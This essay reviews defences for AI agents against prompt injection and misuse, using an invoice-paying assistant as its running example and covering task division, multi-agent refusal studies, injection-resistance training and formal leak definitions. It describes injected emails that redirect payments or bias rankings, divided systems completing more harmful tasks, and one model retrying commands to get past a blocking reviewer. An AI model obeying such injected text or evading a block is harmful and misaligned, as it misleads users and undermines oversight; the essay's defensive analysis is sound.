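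Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes two ways to oversee a system. Developers can supervise its outcomes, rewarding whatever scores well, or its process, checking that each step makes sense. Ought's example of a process is a literature review on iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, finds candidate studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. Someone who doubts the answer can look up which studies the system dropped and why. Ought calls this "safety by construction" because trust rests on understanding each component's role rather than on a score that the system might learn to game.

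Dividing a system into components doesn't guarantee that people can understand what each one does. Ought's counterexample is MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level using three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. Its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, so the apparent world model need not represent anything a person would recognise. Similarly, if developers trained a payment pipeline's reader and planner jointly on completed payments, a field called "urgency" might end up encoding whatever information helped the planner, and an auditor who took the label literally would be misled. Ought expects constant pressure towards joint training, because it can almost always improve any single measure of performance.

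There was little evidence for the approach when Ought began. Its *Progress update* (July 2018) reported only informal experiments with single users. A person who breaks down a problem alone remembers the whole of it, so those experiments revealed little about workers who each see only one part. Ought later tested whether people could evaluate structured arguments about film reviews piece by piece, and its *Factored Cognition* tutorial applied the idea to programs that call language models.

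Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work Ought built on, addresses attacks more directly in *Universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, and hopes to combine many agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. The group would break a large query into simpler pieces. This should help against manipulation that takes a long conversation to build up, because no member would see all of it. It helps less against a one-sentence hostile instruction, which fits inside a small piece.

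### Role architectures and the open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, applied a similar idea to large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts a unitary agent, which forms plans internally and then acts on them, with what he calls an *open agency*. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt and several models propose plans. Other models criticise the proposals, people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and money.

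On oversight, Drexler argues that a plan in an open agency must exist as a description outside the model that wrote it, and not only as activity inside a network, because other components have to act on it. He concedes in a footnote that human readers may understand such descriptions only "with caveats", and suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. That filter would catch a muddled plan, but not a clear one whose stated reasons are false.

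Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures*, argues that a model in a fixed role is much easier to secure than a public chatbot. Anyone can ask a public chatbot anything, whereas a model with designated inputs and a limited set of actions has to behave well only in its role. The invoice reader, for instance, never encounters most of the manipulation that a public chatbot does, but it still receives hostile invoices because invoices are its designated input.

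Drexler also wants each proposal, evaluation and action to carry limited stakes, so that people can use models that usually do roughly what is intended but occasionally make serious mistakes. This approach suits projects that people can review as they go. A bank transfer may be hard to reverse, so the invoice assistant would need a payment limit or a delay to get the same benefit.

A common objection to single-purpose components is that simple, general systems have repeatedly beaten elaborate ones in machine learning. Drexler answers that this history concerns how researchers build and train models, and that one general model can fill many specialised roles. Ought was less confident, noting that vision and language processing both began with more structured systems, which end-to-end training then replaced.

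Drexler's answer makes roles easy to create, since two similar roles may need only different prompts. But he also stresses that splitting up the work does not split up the competence. The same large model could fill every role, and its weaknesses would then be present in all of them.

### A proof about two oracles

Villa, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, offer a formal argument for dividing the work. They use the term *AIOracle* for any system that learns from data and then turns a prompt and some context into a result, which covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. A result is valid if it is correct, useful and harmless. The proof splits this into two conditions:

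valid = helpful ∧ harmless

where "∧" means that both must hold, and "helpful" covers correct and useful. A *creative* oracle proposes a result that should be helpful. A *boring* oracle receives the prompt, the context and the proposal, and answers "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, the user gets the proposal, and otherwise the user gets nothing.

The boring oracle has a narrower job than the creative oracle, because it judges an answer and doesn't have to produce one. Villa and colleagues still expect the two to be about equally complex, and think this may be unavoidable.

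An oracle is *p-complete* if it gives a valid result with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it. It is *secure* if an attacker with realistic computing power can raise its failure rate above 1 − p by only a small amount. The theorem is that the decomposition is *sound*, meaning that if both oracles are complete and secure for their own jobs, so is the pair.

The proof adds up the ways to fail. If the creative oracle does its job with probability p₁ and the boring one with probability p₂, then for the pair

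p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

With values of 0.98 and 0.97, the pair succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. The maximum failure rates also add under attack, so if an attacker can make one oracle fail in at most 4 percent of cases and the other in at most 6 percent, the pair fails in at most 10 percent. The oracles needn't fail independently, since the sum already covers the case in which their failures never coincide. The upper bound on the pair's failure rate is higher than the bound for either oracle alone, so the theorem doesn't show that two weak oracles make a strong one.

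The theorem assumes that the boring oracle is already secure, which is a demanding assumption for a language-model pipeline. In the proof, an attacker may choose the text that the boring oracle reads, including the proposal. If the boring oracle is a language model, this assumes the resistance to hostile text that is in dispute. The validity test is also a problem. Villa and colleagues stress that no program can compute whether a result is helpful and harmless, so developers can't measure p₁ and p₂ directly and have to estimate them from human judgements. The theorem also excludes trivial attacks, such as teaching a model during training that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

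The proof sketch treats every failure of the pair as a failure of one of the oracles. But if the creative oracle proposes something helpful but harmful and the boring oracle correctly rejects it, the user gets no answer even though neither oracle has failed. The bound covers this case only if an empty answer counts as valid after a correct refusal.

Villa and colleagues propose that the creative oracle write code structured and documented well enough for the boring oracle to verify before anything runs. An attacker who controls the creative oracle has no reason to make it comply. But if the boring oracle rejects whatever it can't verify, the main effect of such an attack is that the user's task goes unfinished.

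Villa and colleagues' review of existing systems illustrates how hard the security assumption is to meet. In Conseca, a model writes a security policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. They object that this uses one language model to secure another, leaving the policy writer open to the same class of attack as the planner. They also describe how a hijacked planner could predict the policy and propose a series of actions that each look harmless, exploiting the fact that Conseca checks actions one at a time.

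### The invoice assistant, divided by judgement

On this view, the invoice assistant's reader and planner each do too much. The reader both chooses an email and interprets it, and the planner decides both whether to pay and how. A finer division might look like this, with each message limited to named fields of a fixed type.

| Component | What it reads | Message it sends | What an auditor can check |
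|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | The user's request and the sender, date and subject of each email | One email's identifier | Whether this is the bill the user meant |
| Extractor | That email | Order number, amount, due date, account number | Each value against the email |
| Matcher (ordinary code) | The extracted values and the company's records | Supplier identifier, amount ordered, amount billed, due date, and whether the account number matches the one on file | Each value against its source |
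| Assessor | The matcher's message | "Pay", "hold" or "ask the user", with a reason from a fixed list | Whether the decision fits those values |
| Checker | The user's request, the matcher's message and the assessor's decision | "Accept" or "reject" | Whether the payment is one the user asked for |
| Executor (ordinary code) | The accepted decision, with the supplier and amount from the matcher | A payment instruction to the bank | Whether the payment is identical to the accepted one |

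The checker acts as the boring oracle. The types matter because free text is hard to check. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) argues that only another language model can judge what a free-text message means, and that hostile text may steer that model too. With types, ordinary code can check that an amount is a number and that an order exists.

Suppose the assistant pays Harlow Paper £12,500 for an order worth £1,250. An auditor reads the messages in sequence and finds that the email had the right amount but the extractor added a zero. The assessor then returned "pay" although the two amounts it received did not match. The developers have two faults to fix and can test each repair separately. With a single agent, they might have only a long transcript and the agent's own account of what went wrong.

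When the thief's invoice appears to come from a familiar supplier, the extractor copies the false account number correctly, the matcher reports that it differs from the one on file, and the assessor should ask the user. The messages between the components make it easy to reconstruct what happened. But the protection comes from checking the account number against the company's records, and a single agent could benefit from the same check if ordinary code performed it before every payment.

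*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) provides a useful checklist for such a design: actions must follow the user's intent, their arguments must come only from authorised data, nobody may distort the agent's judgements, and tools must do only what they declare. The typed messages help an auditor most with the second requirement, because each value has a visible source. They help less with the third. An auditor can easily check "Pay, because the amounts match" against the amounts, but when a decision depends on a vaguer judgement, such as whether a bill looks unusual, a reason from a fixed list reveals little about how the model reached that decision.

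### What a narrow prompt leaves open

Some of the benefits follow from the structure alone. Code can keep the email from the assessor, and the size of the messages limits what an earlier component can pass on. A message that can take n different values conveys at most log₂ n bits. If the matcher did more of the checking and sent only three yes-or-no answers, on whether the amounts agree, the account matches and the bill is due, its message would have eight possible values and carry at most 3 bits. A summary of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 1,560 bits. A tester could try all eight values, and might then notice that a simple rule could replace the assessor's model. A false answer to one of the three questions could still release a payment.

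These benefits depend on code that controls the components' inputs and messages. If a developer only gave one model four prompts, naming it selector, extractor, assessor and checker in turn, the system would have only role separation, even if its diagram looked just like the pipeline in the table. Role separation alone limits neither what a component reads nor what it can cause, so the argument from narrow inputs would not apply.

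Other benefits need to be tested empirically. Readable messages between components help an auditor only if they reflect what the components actually relied on and let people find faults faster. A checker adds less if it uses the same underlying model as the assessor and the same text misleads both. A model might also be more accurate on a small task, or less accurate because it lacks information that the designer didn't expect it to need.

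*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in separating a model from the software around it. The separation makes tools modular and governance easier, but it also creates a bottleneck. For the invoice assistant, the bottleneck is the list of fields. Suppose Harlow Paper's email ends with the sentence "This replaces last week's invoice, so please don't pay both." The extractor has no field for that, so the warning never reaches the assessor. The order is valid, the amount matches and the account is familiar, so the company pays twice.

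## The case for one well-trained agent that sees the whole task

A single agent that read Harlow Paper's whole email would have seen the warning about paying twice. It might also have noticed that a supplier who usually writes two polite lines was demanding payment within the hour. Neither detail fits into a field for the amount or the due date. The case for a single agent starts from the loss of such details. Whether an action is safe often depends on details from several parts of a task, and a designer who divides the task has to guess which ones will matter.

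Splitting up a task can also hide a harmful purpose. Suppose a user asks the assistant to produce fake invoices in Harlow Paper's name and send them to its customers. An agent that sees this request can refuse it. If a planner splits the request up, one component copies a logo, another fills in a table of amounts, and another sends some attachments. Each job is routine office work, so unless the planner refuses, probably no component will.

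Recognising an injection takes a similar comparison. An order to forward the inbox is suspicious when it appears in a supplier's email and the user asked only to pay a bill, although users sometimes do want their inbox forwarded. The Dual LLM pattern keeps the user's request and the email apart, so perhaps neither of its models can spot the mismatch. A single agent could spot it because it sees both, but it also reads the hostile text while holding the authority to act on it, so its safety depends heavily on its training.

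OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to identify injection attempts, alongside many other situations, in the hope of developing "judgment that generalizes to new situations". OpenAI doesn't rely on the model alone, and also monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour. The case for a single agent is therefore best understood as a claim that effort put into the model's own robustness improves safety more than effort put into dividing the work.

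### One model in thirteen arrangements

The most direct evidence that dividing work among agents can make a system less safe comes from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, an ICML paper by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026). They ran three single-agent benchmarks of harmful requests on multi-agent systems, keeping the prompts and scoring rules the same. The benchmarks were BrowserART (100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser), RedCode-Gen (160 requests for harmful code) and OS-Harm (44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer). They also gave every system 42 or 50 legitimate tasks in each environment.

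The 13 arrangements vary who does what, how the agents communicate and what they remember. The baseline is a standalone agent with all the tools. Three arrangements pair a planner with one executor, which receives a general goal, a detailed list of steps, or a single action at a time. Three more give the planner two, three or four specialists with different tools. In the four-specialist browser version, for example, one agent opens pages, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one clicks. All communication in these six designs goes through the planner (a star). Two designs have no planner, and four specialists either work in a fixed order (a chain) or delegate freely to each other (a mesh). The remaining four start from the star or the mesh with four specialists and let agents see either their own earlier reasoning or the full history of every agent.

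Each run ends in one of four ways: the system refuses during planning, an agent refuses after receiving its part of the work, the system takes at least one harmful action without finishing, or it completes the harmful task. GPT-4o, the main model in the study, refused during planning in 75 percent of the BrowserART tasks when it worked alone. It refused later in 1 percent, took some harmful action without finishing in 14 percent and completed the task in 10 percent.

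The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in the nine arrangements without extra memory.

| Arrangement | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Planner and executor, general goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Planner and executor, detailed steps | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Planner and executor, one action at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
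| Planner and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Planner and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Planner and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

On BrowserART, replacing a single agent with a planner and two specialists almost quadrupled the number of harmful tasks completed. The specialist designs also completed slightly more of the legitimate browser tasks, 95 to 98 percent against 93 percent for the standalone agent. A developer who tested only ordinary performance would therefore have had a reason to choose one of the riskier designs.

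Every way of dividing the work among agents made GPT-4o more dangerous on RedCode-Gen. The worst was the chain, in which agents design, code, review and test in that order. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this resembles normal engineering so closely that a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time it reaches the later agents. Refusals during planning fell from 84 percent to 8 percent. Adding specialists to the star reduced the harm on RedCode-Gen, but on BrowserART even the best specialist star was far worse than the standalone agent.

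The OS-Harm results are much weaker evidence. There were only 44 tasks, so the rise from 4.5 to 15.9 percent means seven completed tasks instead of two. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the legitimate desktop tasks in any arrangement, so it may have left some harmful tasks unfinished because it couldn't do them, although the harmful tasks were often simpler.

Small gaps in the other columns also call for caution. The difference between 10 percent and 3 percent on BrowserART is seven tasks. Language models did the scoring, and the researchers corrected the errors they found, but a spot-check of a tenth of the remaining logs showed a 7 percent discrepancy rate. Errors of that size can't explain the jumps from 10 to 38 percent and from 9 to 42 percent.

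### Newer models

Hagag and colleagues ran five other models on BrowserART. Qwen3-VL completed 9 percent of the harmful tasks alone and 40 percent with two specialists, and Llama 70B's rate rose from 27 to 42 percent. The other three models' rates changed little across arrangements. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks alone and at most 3 percent in any arrangement, GPT-5-mini completed at most 5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7 percent.

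GPT-5.4 also completed almost no harmful tasks on RedCode-Gen, with none under any division of roles and 2 of 160 in the chain. On OS-Harm, it completed five tasks (11.4 percent) when working alone, seven (15.9 percent) in each of two planner-and-executor designs, and three (6.8 percent) with four specialists.

Counting only completed harmful tasks can make a divided system look safer than it is. When GPT-5.4's planner gave one executor a detailed list of steps on BrowserART, the system completed 3 percent of the harmful tasks but took harmful actions in another 25 percent, compared with 3 percent for the standalone agent. Refusals during planning dropped from 93 to 61 percent, and the system didn't finish many of the tasks it went ahead with.

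Results from the newer models partly support the case for a single agent, since changing the model reduced harm far more reliably than changing the architecture. But the same results weaken the warning against dividing the work. If a well-trained model usually refuses whether it works alone or in a team, a designer with other reasons to divide the work may lose little by doing so.

### Why the divided systems refused less often

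Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise in harm to a gap in responsibility. The planner breaks up the task without judging it, the specialists judge only their own fragments, and no agent assesses the whole. The mesh's result on BrowserART fits this explanation. Each agent in the mesh is responsible for the full task and can see the goal, and the system completed only 7 percent of the harmful tasks.

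Missing context can't be the whole explanation, though, because in a star the planner always receives the user's full request. On BrowserART, GPT-4o had the same information in both setups, but it refused during planning in 82 to 94 percent of cases with a single executor and in only 40 to 45 percent with specialists. Perhaps a model assigned to dispatch work to specialists treats the request as a routing problem, without checking whether anyone should carry it out. If so, the planner's role causes the drop in refusals, and a developer might fix it by changing the planner's instructions or training while keeping the division of work.

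The memory experiments also suggest that specialists didn't go along with harmful tasks only because they couldn't see the purpose. If they had, access to every agent's actions and reasoning should have helped. With full sharing, GPT-4o's rate rose from 31 to 33 percent in the BrowserART star and from 17.5 to 23.8 percent in the RedCode-Gen star. Only its RedCode-Gen mesh improved, from 20.6 to 15.0 percent. Llama 70B's rate in the BrowserART star rose from 35 to 45 percent. In a later summary of their work, Hagag and colleagues count four of GPT-4o's six combinations of layout and environment as modestly more vulnerable with full sharing, one as safer and one as unchanged. They had expected architecture to have similar effects across environments, and they say they still can't fully explain why this didn't happen.

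On BrowserART, a mesh with full sharing, in which every agent could see the whole task, completed 98 percent of the legitimate tasks and 8 percent of the harmful ones, against 93 and 10 percent for the standalone agent. This supports the claim that safety judgement needs context, but not the claim that the context has to belong to a single agent. However, the same arrangement did worse than a single agent on RedCode-Gen.

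### A hostile user and a hostile email

This study tests misuse, so the attacker is the user. Hagag and colleagues state that they did not study indirect prompt injection or include monitors or policy checks. The choice of attacker matters for the dispute over separation because the designs that enforce separation outside the model trust the user's request. CaMeL would carry out a request for fake invoices unless a policy forbade one of the steps. But its designers built it to stop attacks by third parties, so a study of dishonest users can't show that they failed.

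The study's specialists have restricted tools, but this doesn't separate authority in the system as a whole, because the planner can call on all of them and the system can still do everything the standalone agent could. A user who writes the planner's instructions therefore loses no power when the developer splits up the tools. An email sender who controls only a component without tools has much less power.

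Limiting an agent's context may reduce the influence of injected text while making it easier for a dishonest user to get help. An agent that receives only the instruction to click a button doesn't see a hostile email that it might obey, but it also can't tell that the click completes a fraud. Testing for only one of these problems would miss the effect on the other.

On BrowserART, all three designs with a planner and one executor completed fewer harmful tasks than the standalone agent, so division doesn't always make misuse easier. Hagag and colleagues suggest that centralising the reasoning in the planner may have helped. But the gaps are small and the results were reversed on RedCode-Gen, so the case for these designs is no stronger than the general case against division. The researchers don't recommend a return to single agents. They advise developers to test each complete system in the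 setting where it will run, because a model that refuses on its own may not refuse as part of a team.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A single agent that reads hostile text and acts with the user's authority has to weigh instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to train models to do this. They rank the developer's message above the user's, and the user's above tool outputs such as emails and web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with those above it.

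To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers take a request such as writing a poem in Spanish, split it into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and train the model to give the answer it would give to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they train it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training raised robustness by up to 63 percent and also helped against some kinds of attack it had not included. These results are old, but OpenAI still tests whether its newest models follow the same ranking.

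*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the developer's instruction from untrusted data in the model's input. A front end written in ordinary code puts each in its own section, marks the sections with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge a boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it. The design deliberately resembles parameterised database queries, but the code guarantees only that the markers are genuine. The model learns to follow them through training, which doesn't guarantee that it always will. In the paper's tests, the method stopped nearly all the simple, hand-written attacks, but attacks that a program had optimised against the model still often succeeded.

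*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model on what not to say. Each example has an input x containing an injected instruction, a good response y₊ that answers the real instruction, and a bad response y₋ that obeys the injected one. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. StruQ's training rewards only the good response, so it can leave the bad one fairly likely. SecAlign reports attack success rates below 10 percent, including for attacks more sophisticated than those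 in training.

Unlike these methods, *ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings. It rotates the embedding of every token in the data section by 90 degrees, pairing up the numbers and replacing each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The developers then train the model to work with the rotated embeddings. They found that it separated instructions from data better and was more resistant to injection, even without examples of attacks in its training.

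The impossibility argument by Pant and colleagues assumes that instructions and data share embeddings, which is no longer true at the input with ASIDE. A single embedding is usually enough to tell whether a token came from instructions or data. The model can use this distinction but is not forced to act on it. The later layers still mix the two kinds of text, and the rotation is only as reliable as the software that decides which tokens are data.

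A model that had to ignore every instruction in data would fail at the kind of task that FIDES failed at, in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file. A model with good judgement could follow an installation guide until it reached a request for the user's passwords. OpenAI's description of an indirect attack allows for this, since it refers to malicious instructions in third-party content that try to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. The ability to judge which instructions to follow is probably the greatest advantage of a single agent over the stricter forms of separation. It also lets attackers try to persuade the model that their instructions are part of what the user asked for.

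OpenAI now automatically generates many of the attacks it uses in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist these attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

### What developers report

In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of 18. Astra also resisted 99.99 percent of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions.

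An outside test showed a smaller improvement. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants sent more than 272,000 attacks at 13 leading models, and all 13 failed at least sometimes. OpenAI's system card uses 1,810 curated attacks from these competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That chance fell from 27.0 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, a factor of about three. The two tests measure different things, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. But GPT-Red helped to train Astra as well as test it, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular.

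Results for the GPT-5.6 family are another reason not to trust any single test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for OpenAI's indirect attacks of 3.77 percent against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. Sol was the least robust of the three in these tests but the most robust on Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic reports it.

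Anthropic's figures are lower than OpenAI's. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 percent in one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. For Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5 percent. But Anthropic gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0 percent where OpenAI gives 27.0 percent, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. The rates of 2.0 and 8.5 percent therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra.

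The table shows how quickly an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. It compares reported results with the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts if every attempt has the same independent chance p. The older Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a different Gray Swan test, so the rows show the effect of repetition, not progress between models.

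| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The reported rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios but help little in the rest. This is somewhat reassuring for an average user, but an attacker who can choose the target will look for the easy scenarios. The rates also come from prepared attacks, and an adaptive attacker may do better.

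Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, and that extra safeguards reduced this to 2.09 percent. The rate without those safeguards is 14 times the model's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave no breakdown by setting or number of attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements.

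Browsers have been a particular weakness, but Opus 5 seems to have improved on it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of those a user might meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

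Astra also did well on a test that no injection benchmark includes. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions.

Even a system that relies on outside enforcement benefits from a robust model, because a blocked agent may try to get round the barrier. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, in which a second model can block an agent's commands. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and in 0.3 percent it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. Astra made no such attempts.

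Model-level progress doesn't always last, however. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both of those later models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. A developer who relies on the model's judgement therefore has to retest it with every new version. Jailbreaks are a form of misuse, so these regressions don't show that resistance to injection also fell.

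Models differ widely in how well they resist attack. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the company says it funds independently, compares models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time, and that Anthropic's models were nearly as resistant as Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that runs the invoice assistant on one of the weaker models, perhaps to keep its mail on its own servers, can't count on the model to notice a hostile email.

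## Does separation stop adversarial influence, or only some of it?

A company that can't count on its model to notice a hostile email needs to know which attacks separation stops. A fixed plan like CaMeL's prevents such an email from making the invoice assistant forward other mail, even if the email takes complete control of the quarantined model.

The same plan doesn't stop the email with the thief's account number. A policy on provenance labels strict enough to block that payment would also block payment of Harlow Paper's real bill. A fixed plan therefore protects strongly against control influence, except where the plan branches, but hardly at all against data influence.

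### Judgements that break no rule

Data influence can affect judgements as well as facts such as account numbers. Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare quotes from three suppliers and order from the best. The plan is to read the quotes, have the quarantined model rank them, and send an order to the winner. One quote includes the sentence "Leading experts consider this supplier the most reliable in the business." If that sentence moves the supplier to the top, the attacker wins the order without any forbidden action. The user was willing to buy from any of the three, and the quarantined model returned only a name from a fixed list.

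*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls the missing property *judgment integrity* and defines it formally. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision, such as a score or a ranking. An attacker adds some content δ to the data. The addition is task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires that

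J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ

where "d ⊕ δ" means the data with the addition. The paper's main example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives one of them a better score because its text praises itself. The praise adds nothing to the paper's contribution, so the score shouldn't move.

On this standard, the paper rates CaMeL as fully enforcing its requirements on instructions and data flow but as doing nothing for judgement. It gives partial credit for judgement to PromptArmor and PIA-Detection, which look for injected instructions in the input. Some biased judgements come from an explicit order to give a high score, which these filters may catch, though they can't guarantee it. They are a weaker kind of defence than CaMeL but can still prevent some biased judgements that CaMeL does not.

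The definition of judgment integrity doesn't handle lies well. Suppose a supplier falsely promises delivery in two days. If the correct answer is whatever follows from the documents, the lie changes that answer, so judgment integrity allows it to change the ranking. If the correct answer depends on how fast the supplier really delivers, the lie is task-irrelevant and the agent has to ignore it, but an agent with only the documents can't tell that the promise is false. The thief's account number raises the same problem.

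A useless agent can also satisfy the equation by giving every paper the same score, so a test of judgment integrity has to measure benign task success too. Single cases are easy to test by adding praise to a document and checking whether its score changes. This can expose failures, but it can't establish that the property holds for every possible addition.

Separation can help when the designer knows the criteria in advance. The quarantined model could extract the price, delivery date and warranty from each quote, and ordinary code could rank the suppliers by a formula. The formula would then not receive the praise, although it would still receive a false delivery date. This would not work for reviewing papers, because nobody knows how to reduce a scientific contribution to a few fields.

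### An agent compared with one that never obeys

Hostile content can also make a system reveal private data, and researchers have proved more about this kind of influence. They first had to define a leak. The classical standard, *noninterference*, requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. A calendar assistant fails this standard when it answers a meeting request with the user's availability, even though that is its job. Declassification loosens the standard with a policy on what the assistant may release, but someone has to write that policy for each task.

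Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares two agents instead of using a separate policy. Both run the same fixed plan under the same reference monitor. In the *reference agent*, the model never obeys untrusted content. In the real agent, the attacker chooses which content the model treats as an instruction and when it obeys. The real agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

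To define a leak, take two runs t₁ and t₂ that start from secrets σ₁ and σ₂. Write Act(t) for the content that the attacker supplies in run t, and Obs(t) for what the attacker sees. The two runs leak the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ if

Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)

The attacker did the same thing in both runs but saw different results, so the difference reveals something about the user's data. Relative security requires the reference agent to have a pair of runs that leak the same difference, but the attacker's content in those runs may differ from that in the real runs.

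This freedom means the definition allows the assistant to disobey its instructions when doing so is harmless. Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request tells the assistant to send the calendar, and it does. The attacker has gained nothing, because an honest meeting request would also have got them the calendar. But if the email also gets the assistant to send a password-reset code, the assistant has leaked information, since no email would make the reference agent send that code.

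Dongol also describes a case where the definition is too permissive. An agent's plan is to let a stranger guess a secret number and tell them whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the number itself. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart. Yet an honest answer reveals one bit, while the injection reveals the whole number. A stricter version, *uniform* relative security, rejects this case because it doesn't let the attacker's input to the reference agent depend on the secrets.

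### Where the fence has to go

The main positive result concerns a *fence*, a rule that makes the monitor revoke certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content. In Dongol's example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. An instruction hidden in the email makes the model request a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the request. If the monitor revokes the web tool when the agent reads the email, the model can still attempt the request, but the monitor denies it.

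The fence theorem generalises this. If the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure for every plan, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without any visible effect, and the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same, so the attacker sees the same messages in the same order in both runs. This match is close enough to prove the uniform version too.

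The fence has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read. Dongol adapted relative security from work on Spectre, a class of attacks on processors that execute instructions early by guessing which ones the program will need. In a Spectre attack, the leaking instruction is already in the program, so a fence just before it is enough. An injection introduces the leaking call, and the model can make that call at any point after reading the injection.

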